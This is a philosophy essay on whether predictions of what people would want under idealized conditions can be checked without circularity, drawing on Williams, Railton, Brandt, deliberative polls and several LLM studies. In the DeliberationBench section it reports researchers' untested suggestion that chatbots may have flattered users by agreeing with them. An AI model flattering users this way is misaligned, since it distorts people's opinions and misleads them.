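# Circularity in validating predictions of idealized preferences

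## Idealized preferences and what it means to check a prediction of them

An idealized preference is what a person would want under better conditions than their actual ones, such as with fuller information, more time, or in a calmer state. Many philosophers hold that what is good for someone depends on preferences of this kind rather than on what the person currently wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach back to John Stuart Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi among those who developed or endorsed it.

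An idealized preference is what a person would want under better conditions. Nobody can observe it directly, because the person in those conditions does not exist. People still predict such preferences. A daughter tells the doctors what her unconscious father would have wanted had he understood the operation, and a friend warns that you would think differently after a night's sleep. Checking such a prediction requires something observable to stand in for the preference, and choosing the stand-in means choosing which conditions count as better. The check may therefore assume the theory it is supposed to test, which is the charge of circularity. How serious the charge is depends on what the theories require and what a check can consist of.

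### Why philosophers look past actual wants

The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. A consideration on the other side is that, if he did drink it, his desire and belief would explain the act just as they would if the bottle held gin. But Williams thinks reasons concern both what explains people's actions and what people could conclude by deliberating well, and this man's deliberation would start from a false belief. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on that belief, while his desire for gin does not but would not be satisfied by the bottle's contents.

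The drinker in the petrol case lacks only one fact and would accept the correction at once. Sobel's examples are a little less simple. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In another, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. The woman lacks knowledge about herself, her sweetheart and their future, while the other person lacks an experience, which a description might not replace.

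An *idealization theory* specifies the conditions under which a person's verdict determines, or best shows, what is valuable for that person. The information, duration, emotional state and social setting that the theory requires are its *idealizing conditions*, and what the person would want or judge under them is the *idealized verdict*. The philosopher David Enoch has challenged idealization itself, asking why anyone who grounds value in people's wants should idealize those wants at all. Those who do idealize disagree considerably about what the result would be.

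In 1952, Roderick Firth explained moral claims by the reactions of an ideal observer who knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. This observer is no particular person, and it answers questions about right and wrong more than about what would suit one person's life. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt considered an actual person's desires instead. He counted desires as rational if they survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time.

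In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines an adviser, A+, who is a person, A, given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want his ordinary self to want if he were to find himself in A's actual circumstances. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis lists which conditions are ideal among the questions his definition leaves open, but he stresses full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question.

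Williams probably requires the least idealization. He starts from the motives a person already has, including loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires, and lets deliberation correct false beliefs, add missing facts and compensate for limited imagination. He does not require omniscience, and an unknown fact gives a person a reason now only if it bears fairly closely and immediately on what they do. Williams accepts that someone who needs medicine has, in this sense, no reason to take it if they really have no interest in staying healthy and no existing motive from which deliberation could lead them to one, though he adds that we are seldom in a position to know this.

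These differences can matter even for small decisions. Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Suppose someone explains dehydration to Lonnie as often and as vividly as Brandt's test requires, and the craving stays. The craving might then pass as rational on Brandt's test, though Lonnie-Plus would still prefer that Lonnie did not have it. Anyone predicting "what Lonnie would want if he knew better" would need to know whether the question is what Lonnie would still crave after the explanations or what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

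### Predictions with an answer key

Most predictions can be checked without circularity. If a forecaster predicts rain on Tuesday, we can check the rain gauge on Wednesday. The gauge may be inaccurate, but whether it rained does not depend on the forecaster's theory of the weather. A record of the right answers that does not depend on the method being tested is called *ground truth*. With enough of it, we can score a forecaster without assuming anything about how forecasting works.

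A *predictor* is any person, statistical model or AI system that forecasts an idealized verdict. Researchers cannot observe the idealized verdict, so they use a *validation proxy* in its place, which is an observable verdict given under specified conditions. The proxy might be what someone says after a week's thought, or after reading the relevant facts. Judging whether a proxy is good requires some idea of how its conditions relate to the idealizing conditions.

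One study close to this subject did have an answer key. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, can reveal what Americans value in a life. They wrote 28 template stories, each describing a whole life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, friendships, hobbies, and the age and cause of death. Within the templates, they randomly varied income, age at death, year of death, hardship at work and earlier good health. Respondents saw pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" After weighting the sample to resemble the adult population, they had 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs before the human results were public, so it could not have learned the answers from its training text.

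Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. Because each story was about as likely to be chosen as the other in its pair, the correlation between their choices is agreement minus disagreement, 0.61 − 0.39, or 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a random person was higher, at 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted which life a person would pick better than another person's choice did.

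Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know themselves. Part of its advantage is that it answers more consistently. When respondents saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49, while the model's agreement with itself was 0.83 or more. To separate noise from differences in taste, the researchers assume that people choose by their true preference some of the time and at random otherwise. The correlation between a person's two answers then equals the chance that neither was random. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, respondents behave as if they answered at random about 30% of the time. With that noise removed, on average about 80% of people prefer the same story in a pair. GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's choice in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons,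 each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The researchers also calculated how much income people would trade for a longer life or for less hardship at work, and on this measure the ranking of the two ways of running the model reversed. The direct answers came within 50% of the human figures, while the reasoned answers missed by between 50% and 150%. So even when real answers are available, which version of the model looks better depends on what one calculates from them.

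All of these results concern people in general. The model's performance did not meaningfully improve when the researchers told it a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes. They say they cannot establish what specific individuals prefer.

An earlier project did try to simulate individuals. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) describes how researchers built an AI agent of each of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview, then gave the agents and the people the same surveys, games and experiments. On a general survey of opinions and behaviour, the agents matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

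### Why the answer key does not carry over

Both designs judge a prediction by whether it matches what the participant said. That is the right standard for predicting what people will say, and Joon Sung Park, who led the Stanford work, can reasonably call the participants' answers "our ground truth". But we idealize preferences because people can be mistaken in what they say they want.

In either study, the man with the bottle would say that he will drink, and a model that predicted this answer would get full marks. If nobody told him about the petrol, he would say the same two weeks later, so his consistency would be perfect too. A model that predicted he would pour it away on reflection would score nothing, although it would be the only one to get the idealized verdict right. Repeating the question removes the variation between a person's answers, but not the errors they make every time.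 The "true preference" in the life-stories model is, in effect, the stable part of people's answers, so it can include those errors.

Abdel Haq and colleagues raise a similar concern. They write that they cannot yet tell whether the model recovers life preferences or copies systematic biases that people share. They suggest testing it in settings where the best decision rule is known but people use shortcuts anyway, to see whether its choices are closer to the rule or to the shortcuts. This seems a good idea where such a rule exists. But nobody could write down a rule for choosing between two whole lives without first deciding what makes a life good for the person who lives it, which is the matter in dispute.

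Researchers could instead try to improve the human answers. The median respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each pair of stories, and researchers could give people an afternoon, a week, or a conversation with someone who has lived a similar life. The resulting answers would be validation proxies, and some might be much better than a quick answer. An afternoon's thought comes close to what Williams asks for in many everyday decisions, but it falls far short of A+. Railton also raises a practical difficulty, which he calls a measurement problem. Giving people the information and abilities needed to idealize their interests may change their psychology, and with it what researchers wanted to observe. He does not think this is enough to justify scepticism, since asking people to reflect on their ordinary preferences can also shift them, but he thinks it calls for caution and a theory of how large the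 disturbance is.

### Mara and the farm

In a hypothetical case, Mara is a biologist in her late thirties with a secure research post. Her parents are giving up the family farm and will sell it unless she takes it over by spring. She hasn't lived there since she was eighteen, has only a rough idea of its debts, and is tired after a bad year in the laboratory. She now says she wants to stay in research. A predictor given twenty years of her letters predicts that, on reflection, she would choose to take over the farm.

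Neither Mara's choice nor her later regret would be enough to show that the predictor is wrong. Staying in her post would not refute it, because it did not forecast what she would do, and people often act without much reflection. If she takes the farm and two winters later wishes she had not, that seems to be stronger evidence against the prediction. But she would also be judging under particular conditions, perhaps after a poor harvest and a month of broken sleep, and two years of farming would have changed her.

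Or suppose that Mara sets aside a long weekend, goes through the accounts, talks to her brother, and still says that she would rather stay. Most people would take this as evidence against the prediction, with some justification. A defender of the predictor can answer that Mara knows the farm only from growing up there and has never had to run it, so she doesn't know what that life would be like and lacks the full imaginative acquaintance Lewis had in mind. Someone closer to Williams may agree about everything Mara said and did over the weekend, but reply that she has reflected enough because she has corrected her false beliefs and consulted her own motives.

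Evidence that seems to support the prediction faces the same difficulty. If Mara comes back from the weekend saying that she would go, this confirms the prediction only if a weekend with the accounts is close enough to the conditions that matter. A critic may say that it wasn't, because she was worn out and wanted to get away from the laboratory. Moving to the most demanding standard, at which Mara knows everything relevant and pictures it perfectly, doesn't solve the problem. Sobel notes a common complaint against theories of that kind, that it would be impossible to know much about what such an idealized person would want.

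Specifying the conditions makes the prediction more definite: "After three days with the accounts and a talk with her brother, Mara will say that she would go." This is easy to check, but what Mara says under those conditions is a validation proxy for her idealized preference, and she could reasonably question the choice of three days and of her brother.

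## The conditions that each validation proxy assumes

Giving Mara three days with the accounts and a talk with her brother determines how long she thinks and whom she consults, but not how much she learns about running a farm, whether she has slept, or whether she would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. Researchers who use a validation proxy can usually control only some such conditions. Idealization theories disagree about which conditions matter, so a proxy that satisfies one theory may be very weak evidence under another.

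### After balanced information

The most obvious way to improve on a quick answer is to give people the relevant facts first, and facts do seem to affect what people want. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed studies that asked seriously ill patients about their care at least twice. In one study, heart-failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment.

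For many decisions, a briefing might meet Williams's condition, as long as it bears on something the person already cares about. It would usually fall short of Brandt's, since few people go over a briefing as often as his test requires, and further short of A+ or the acquaintance Lewis has in mind.

Organizers of public discussions often aim for information that is balanced as well as true. Balance is sensible where people disagree and do not trust one side to choose the facts, but sometimes it makes the information worse. A leaflet for Lonnie with one page in favour of milk and another in favour of clear fluids would be balanced, but a single sentence about his dehydration would help him more. In Mara's case it isn't clear what the two sides are. Somebody would have to decide whether her briefing should cover the price of land, her father's health, or the prospects of biologists in their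 forties.

### After a delay

A researcher can also wait a month and ask again. If the answer is the same, it was probably not a whim. Whether the second answer is better founded than the first depends on what the person did in the meantime. Brandt would value a month spent going over the facts, but A+ would gain nothing from it because A+ has nothing left to learn.

The best evidence on how long serious preferences last comes from medicine, because people who write living wills rely on their preferences lasting. The evidence looked fairly reassuring in 2014, when Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues published *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*. They could calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same in 24 articles, and it was above 70% in 17 of them. Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 later studies, with 5,711 patients, and in ten of them more than half of the patients changed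 their goals or preferences.

Part of this difference probably comes from how Murali and colleagues count unstable patients. They treat a patient as unstable after any change during the study, so patients who answer more often have more chances to be counted. Suppose that patients have a 15% chance of changing their answer each time someone asks again. Then 15% will have changed at least once after one repeat, and 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%, will have done so after six, the most repeats in any of the 25 studies. Consistent with this, in the review's 15 better studies each additional round of questions went with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

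Reviewers can also describe the same result in opposite ways. Murali and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals in a Canadian study by Campos and others (2022), but *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites the same study as evidence of considerable shifts.

The stability of people's preferences also depends on the topic. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers questioned frail older people three times over 24 weeks. Among those who answered every time, 86% were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% about the importance of extending life. A delay would therefore be a fairly easy test for a prediction about comfort, but the result for a prediction about life-prolonging treatment could well depend on when it is checked.

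### After living with the choice

Someone who has lived with a choice has the acquaintance that Lewis asks for, at least with the option they took. This is an advantage. Slides from the National Academies on advance directives for dementia cite people's tendency to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being as one reason to limit such directives. But the slides also describe dementia as a transformative experience and mention that people's selves and interests change over time. A person who has lived through such a change may know more about the new life but also care about different things.

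The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and leaves instructions not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect in that way, but she likes gardening and music and may still have meaningful attachments to people. If a predictor had forecast that she would want treatment, her written instructions would contradict the forecast, while her later behaviour would seem to support it.

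Philosophers disagree about which of these should guide her doctors. Ronald Dworkin gives authority to the earlier self once the person has lost the capacity for autonomy. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests in having what one cares about come true. A critical interest can outlast the experience of having it. For example, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made now can affect only the present and future, so the patient's current interests should guide it. Dworkin can answer that we can still satisfy some past interests, like the sailor's.

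Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that authority depends on a capacity, but thinks Dworkin has chosen the wrong one. A patient who is too confused to act on her values may still have them, for example if she cares about her family, and Jaworska thinks this is enough for her present interests to count. Seana Shiffrin sets a still lower standard, because she thinks even the ability to make choices and control one's own experience deserves protection. Jeff McMahan argues that the earlier and later selves have only weak reasons for concern about each other, since the psychological connection between them is so weak. He nevertheless sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person.

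These views about how to treat the patient also affect what would validate a prediction about her. If Dworkin is right, her contentment in the garden is hardly evidence against a prediction that she would refuse treatment. Dresser would consider it highly relevant.

Parliament has settled some of this by rule for England and Wales. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an earlier refusal of treatment applies only once the patient can no longer decide, and there are exceptions. One exception covers circumstances that the patient did not anticipate and that would have changed the decision. To apply it, doctors have to predict what the patient would have decided with better foresight, which is an idealized verdict that the patient can no longer confirm.

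Another exception covers patients who have acted in a way clearly inconsistent with the refusal. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?* points out that the wording is ambiguous and that it is unclear when actions after the loss of capacity count. Much of the philosophers' dispute is about these actions.

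A long time horizon also matters when a predictor estimates people's interests without asking them. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave four language models biographies of 100 invented American voters. The models predicted how each voter would vote on various policies. They then estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter over time, and the researchers turned these estimates into votes. In one version, the models scored both options for each of six five-year periods, and each period counted for less than the one before by a constant factor.

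For Mara, the choice of discount factor alone could reverse the answer. Suppose research scores 60 in every period, while the farm scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five. The farm is then 30 points behind research in the first period and 10 points ahead in each later one. If each period counts half as much as the previous one, the later gains are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125), or about 9.7 points, which is less than the 30 lost, so she should stay in research. If each period counts nine-tenths as much, the gains are worth about 36.9 points, and she should take the farm.

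When Fulay and colleagues gave more weight to the long term, the votes moved closer to expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. On contested subjects, they moved towards the model's answer when it was given no voter to consider. With GPT-4o, support for increasing immigration rose from 66% of the invented voters to 98%. Models sometimes moved in opposite directions, with support for higher tariffs rising from 63% to 99% with Claude Sonnet and falling from 64% to 3% with GPT-4o mini. The voters were invented and the models are now old, but the difficulty seems general. A predictor asked about thirty years of someone's life has to fill in a great deal, and waiting thirty years to check the prediction is impractical.

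### In a calm state

People often advise against deciding while angry or exhausted, and Firth's ideal observer is dispassionate by definition. Psychologists call states such as hunger, thirst, fear and craving "hot", and their absence "cold". A *hot-cold empathy gap* occurs when someone in one state misjudges what they would want in the other. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, for example, smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one while craving it.

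The findings on hunger are among the more dependable. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks that they would receive a week later, and found that current appetite affected the choice. *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, by Fisher and Rangel, later found a similar effect on bids for food by varying how hungry people were when they bid and how hungry they would be when they ate.

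A comparable result about thirst has held up less well. Kramer and colleagues gave 33 adults salty pretzels and then asked whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Only 21% chose pretzels, compared with 66% of 32 other adults who had eaten none and answered after a lecture. But the two groups were tested in different settings. In *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 198 students to eat pretzels or sit quietly. Pretzels were the choice of 20% of those who had eaten them and 21% of those who had sat quietly. Thirstier students in both groups were still more likely to choose water. Thirst may have influenced their choice, but people who habitually drink a lot of water might also report more thirst.

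Even the stronger evidence gives only limited support for treating calm as an idealizing condition. In Fisher and Rangel's experiment, hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for a snack they would eat when hungry. So asking everyone when they are full would replace one error with another of almost the same size.

Both errors are errors only by comparison with what people want at the time of eating. Read and van Leeuwen state this assumption openly, writing that the relevant preferences are "those that will prevail when the consequences occur". This seems right for snacks. The rule would be controversial for someone deciding now whether to keep cigarettes in the house, because she may well want her calm preference to prevail over the later craving. In the dementia case, it would also favor the later self's preferences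 without any argument about autonomy or critical interests.

Calm people can misunderstand their past as well. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, people who were not tired underestimated how much fatigue had influenced behaviour, including their own, and attributed it to other causes. Suppose Mara, exhausted in February, wrote to a friend that she wanted to leave the laboratory. When she rereads the letter in August after a holiday, she may conclude that she must have been unhappy with the research itself. Her calm judgement would then rest on a mistake she might not have made in February.

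Weak evidence also suggests that a mild hot state can help. In the three small studies in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, moderately hungry students made more advantageous choices, though the researchers warn that extreme hunger would probably do harm.

Calming down can remove a distortion or an insight, and which it removes seems to depend on what the emotion is about. A shopper's hunger in the supermarket is a poor guide to what they will want to eat next week. The distress of a dying patient is harder to classify. Murali and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chochinov and others, who asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotional state. Another study in the review found that patients who felt helpless or hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from prolonging life towards improving its quality.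 A doctor who follows Firth might wait for the hopelessness to lift before asking patients what they want. Someone closer to Lewis could reply that these patients finally appreciate what more treatment would be like, and that a calmer person would not. The measurements are compatible with either interpretation.

### When the answer stays the same

Someone who distrusts all these conditions might impose none and check only whether a person's answers are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this check for the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate or compare a language model's answers and a company trains the model to produce answers that would score well. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these ratings do not express preferences at all.

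The researchers propose four tests of whether a preference is genuine. Someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer when asked again later, when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the options appear in a different order. Their answers to related questions should also be consistent with each other. The researchers also expect genuine preferences to predict what people actually choose.

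Many ratings are inconsistent. One person rated a user's "Hello" and the model's friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a model were. Where the researchers judged two requests equivalent, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

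Failing such a test is a good reason to doubt an answer. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A patient who accepts an operation under the first description and refuses it under the second has not yet given a verdict on the operation. The order of the options can matter too, even in a simple choice between pretzels and water. In Mazachowsky and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the students chose water when the question mentioned it first, and 73.5% did when it came second. Under all of the idealization theories, an idealized verdict should not depend on how the options are described or ordered.

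But it is less clear why passing the consistency tests should give an answer authority. The researchers point out one limit. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass while answering different questions. The tests also miss lasting errors, such as the petrol drinker's, and prejudices that survive every rewording. Some instability also comes from learning, so a patient who changes her mind after understanding her prognosis would look less consistent than one who never understood it.

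Brandt's theory offers perhaps the best case for stability, since he tests whether a desire survives exposure to the relevant facts. But a desire that only survives a rephrasing of the question has passed a much easier test. Williams would allow a person's motives to change as they deliberate and imagine the alternatives, so he has no reason to prefer answers that never change. For Railton, the stability of someone's actual answers matters only if it helps show what A+ would want.

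Even the tests rest on judgments about meaning and relevance. Someone has to decide that the two reactor requests are equivalent, and a rater could object that increasing power sounds like part of an operator's job. Ghafouri and colleagues also classify some inconsistent ratings as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, because they think a routine greeting gives nobody a plausible basis for a preference. That judgment is reasonable for "Hello", but for less trivial matters, what a person could sensibly care about is one of the things an idealization theory is supposed to explain.

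Favoring consistent raters also changes the results. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated the requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment for 18.6% of requests. Consistent raters may pay closer attention and notice more dangers, or people who find most things harmful may have an easier time being consistent. The researchers leave open whether using their tests to filter or weight the ratings would improve the trained models.

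### After group deliberation

A deliberative poll controls several conditions. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organizers ask a representative random sample of citizens for their opinions on a set of proposals. The participants then read vetted and balanced materials, talk in small structured groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the same questions again.

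The second set of answers is a validation proxy for the idealized verdict of a whole public. The organizers fix the information and the social setting, and they allow more time than an ordinary survey does. This suits a theory on which citizens should decide common questions by hearing each other's reasons. It would suit Mara's decision much less. A dozen strangers might raise facts that she had missed, but she could reasonably deny that she needs their company to know what she wants. Firth might welcome some distance from her family because his observer is impartial, whereas on Williams's view she has to deliberate partly from her loyalties to them.

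Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's opinions. They wanted to distinguish good influence from bad without first agreeing on which political opinions are right. The four polls they chose were held in America between 2019 and 2023 and covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the design of AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked each for their opinions on the proposals in one of twelve topics. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest, a control group, chatted with a model about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

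The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who had them said their views had changed. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in views after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the proposals on chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). These p-values are the chances of finding an association at least this strong if there were none. The control group showed no clear association, so the association seems to come from discussing the topic.

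The result was less favourable for the spread of opinion. The researchers measured spread by the standard deviation, which is larger when answers, here on a scale from 0 to 10, lie further apart. It had fallen by 0.13 in the polls, but after the conversations with models it rose by 0.10 for the chatbot proposals and 0.11 for the others. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain how much of the rise the conversations caused. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls. After the conversations it was practically unchanged (0.03 wider), though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

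An invented example shows how the averages can match while the spreads differ. Four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. After a deliberative poll, they rate it 4, 5, 7 and 8. After talking to a chatbot, they would have rated it 2, 5, 8 and 9. The average is 6 either way, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.6 in the poll and rises to about 2.7 with the chatbot. The person who started at 2 moved towards the others only in the poll.

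Whether the models pass therefore depends on why one trusts deliberation. If a poll has authority because it shows which way informed opinion moves on average, the six models did reasonably well. If deliberation is valued for bringing opponents closer together, the results are disappointing, even allowing for the uncertainty about the control group. If it matters because people have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree, the models did not provide that, regardless of how the averages moved.

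A wider spread might even be an improvement, since some participants may have begun with a vague answer near the middle and then worked out where their own values led them. A theory that idealizes each person separately gives no reason to expect better thinking to make people agree. The average also would not show whether any particular participant had changed their mind for the better. Using a different model would not have helped much, because the six did not differ significantly overall in how they affected opinions, but choosing a different feature of deliberation could have changed the result for all of them.

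Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls as a standard because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that such a poll is a fair way to form an opinion about them. Participants learn relevant facts, hear opposing views, and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. The researchers conclude that influence in the same direction as a poll is *prima facie* more desirable than influence that is not, meaning that they presume it is better unless someone finds a reason against it. They warn against exaggerating the result on polarization, since the changes still resembled those in the polls within groups that shared a party or initial opinion. They suggest, but did not test, that the models may have flattered users by agreeing with them, which opponents in a group would be less likely to do.

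The researchers also acknowledge limits. Experts must choose the briefing materials, and they cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, so even this standard represents what people would think given the facts of a particular year. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because relevant information had changed since the last poll.

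This is a sensible defence of deliberative polls, but it supports the test of the models less directly. It concerns how people reach their opinions, while the main comparison concerns which opinions they end up with, so a matching result would not show that a model's process has the same merits. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may change minds in quite different ways even when the results match, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on the comparison.

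They also acknowledge that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for instance by giving them a fact that moves them in the opposite direction. It would be wrong to penalize the model for this, so they recommend investigating large differences case by case. But the investigator could not use the poll to decide which change of mind was better.

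## The circularity argument and how far it reaches

Every validation proxy favours some idealization theories over others. A critic can turn this into a general argument against checking predictions of idealized verdicts:

1. Nobody can observe an idealized verdict, so anyone checking a prediction of one has to compare it with a validation proxy.
2. A match with the proxy is evidence for the prediction only if people's verdicts under the proxy's conditions tend to agree with their idealized verdicts.
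3. Whether they tend to agree depends on what the idealizing conditions are, and idealization theories disagree about that.
4. So anyone who treats a match as evidence relies on an idealization theory, or at least on some claim about the idealizing conditions.
5. A check that relies on a theory gives that theory no independent support.

The critic concludes that these checks can never show an idealization theory is right, and that a predictor's success should not impress anyone who holds a different theory.

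Most of this seems correct, but "circular" can mean several things here. The critic may mean that the theory cannot fail the check, that the check assumes the theory is true, or that nobody could defend the choice of proxy without using the standards in dispute. These objections differ in how often they apply and how seriously they weaken the validation.

### When the theory cannot fail

Suppose a theory holds that what is good for Mara is whatever she would choose after three days with the farm's accounts and a talk with her brother. Researchers then give her exactly those three days and that talk. On this theory, her answer is the idealized verdict itself rather than a proxy for it. Whether she chooses the farm or research, the theory implies that her choice is good for her, so her answer can't count against the theory.

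Her answer does not confirm the theory, but the predictor can fail, since it forecast one answer and she may give the other. This is an unusually good test of the predictor because researchers can observe what it was supposed to predict.

Few theories are open to this complaint. No proxy reproduces the conditions of Railton's A+. Brandt's test is probably the closest to one researchers could carry out, although making the facts ideally vivid would be hard. Even a theory that cannot fail its own procedure can fail in another way. If Lonnie's craving for milk persists after all the explanations and we still think that milk is bad for him, our judgement gives us a reason, independent of the procedure, to doubt Brandt's theory.

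### Testing a predictor and testing a theory

More often, the proxy falls short of the theory's conditions, and researchers choose it because it resembles them. A hospital might score predictions of patients' wishes against what patients say after a week's thought and a long talk with a doctor, because its ethicists believe that informed reflection matters. If a predictor is right 80% of the time, that doesn't show that informed reflection matters, because the hospital assumed this when it chose the week and the talk, and would still have assumed it if the score had been 40%.

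The hospital's study can measure how well the predictor forecasts what patients want after a week and a talk. This tests the predictor given the theory that what patients want at that point shows what is good for them, but the study cannot test the theory itself.

Driving tests have the same structure. An examiner can find out which candidates meet the standard without finding out whether the standard picks out safe drivers. But a government could check the standard by looking at the candidates' accidents over the next five years. No comparable record exists for idealized preferences, because even later regret, as in Mara's case, is only another verdict.

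Researchers can take a theory for granted if they say they are doing so. When Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls to judge chatbots, they defended the polls separately and did not treat the chatbots' results as evidence for the polls.

### The problem of the criterion

The hospital could try to defend its proxy by arguing that a week's thought is better than a day's. It might report that patients who took a week had fewer regrets, but this treats later regret as a standard, which someone who agrees with Dworkin about the authority of the earlier self need not accept. Or it might report that patients, on reflection, were glad to have reflected, but this relies on reflection to justify reflection. It could also let patients choose the conditions by their own standards, but the only support for those standards may be the standards themselves.

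This resembles a problem that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Chisholm's (1982) *The Problem of the Criterion* presents a version adapted from Montaigne. To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure for separating true appearances from false ones. To know whether the procedure is good, we have to know whether it separates them. But we cannot know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

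Chisholm compares this with sorting apples. We can sort good apples from bad because we already know how each kind looks, feels and tastes. With beliefs, we are still looking for a method, and we seem to need some already sorted beliefs to find it. He therefore distinguishes the question of what we know from that of how to decide whether we know something. "Methodists", in his sense, start with a criterion of knowledge and use it to work out what they know. "Particularists" start with things they take themselves to know and work out a criterion from those. Sceptics hold that nobody can answer either question, because we would have to answer the other one first.

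Depaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, applied the problem to morality, where the questions are which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For idealized preferences, the questions would be which of a person's verdicts show what is good for them, and under which conditions they do so. A methodist might start with complete and vivid information as the condition and then accept whatever A+ wants. A particularist might start with the man and the petrol, take it as obvious that drinking it would be bad for him and that the missing fact explains his mistake, and conclude that information belongs among the idealizing conditions.

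Chisholm sides with the particularists. He objects that a methodist begins with a broad generalization and gives no reason for choosing it over another. The objection has some force here, since anyone who starts with full information as the criterion has to explain why information matters more than calm or experience. But particularism works only where there are clear cases. Mara's case is not clear, and theories that agree about the petrol disagree about her.

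Chisholm does not claim to refute his opponents either. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and adds that the sceptic does so too. The only support he offers for his own approach, particularism, is "the fact that we do know many things, after all". The philosopher Robert Amico complains that this gives no independent reason to prefer particularism. He seems to be right, though Chisholm hardly claimed to have such a reason.

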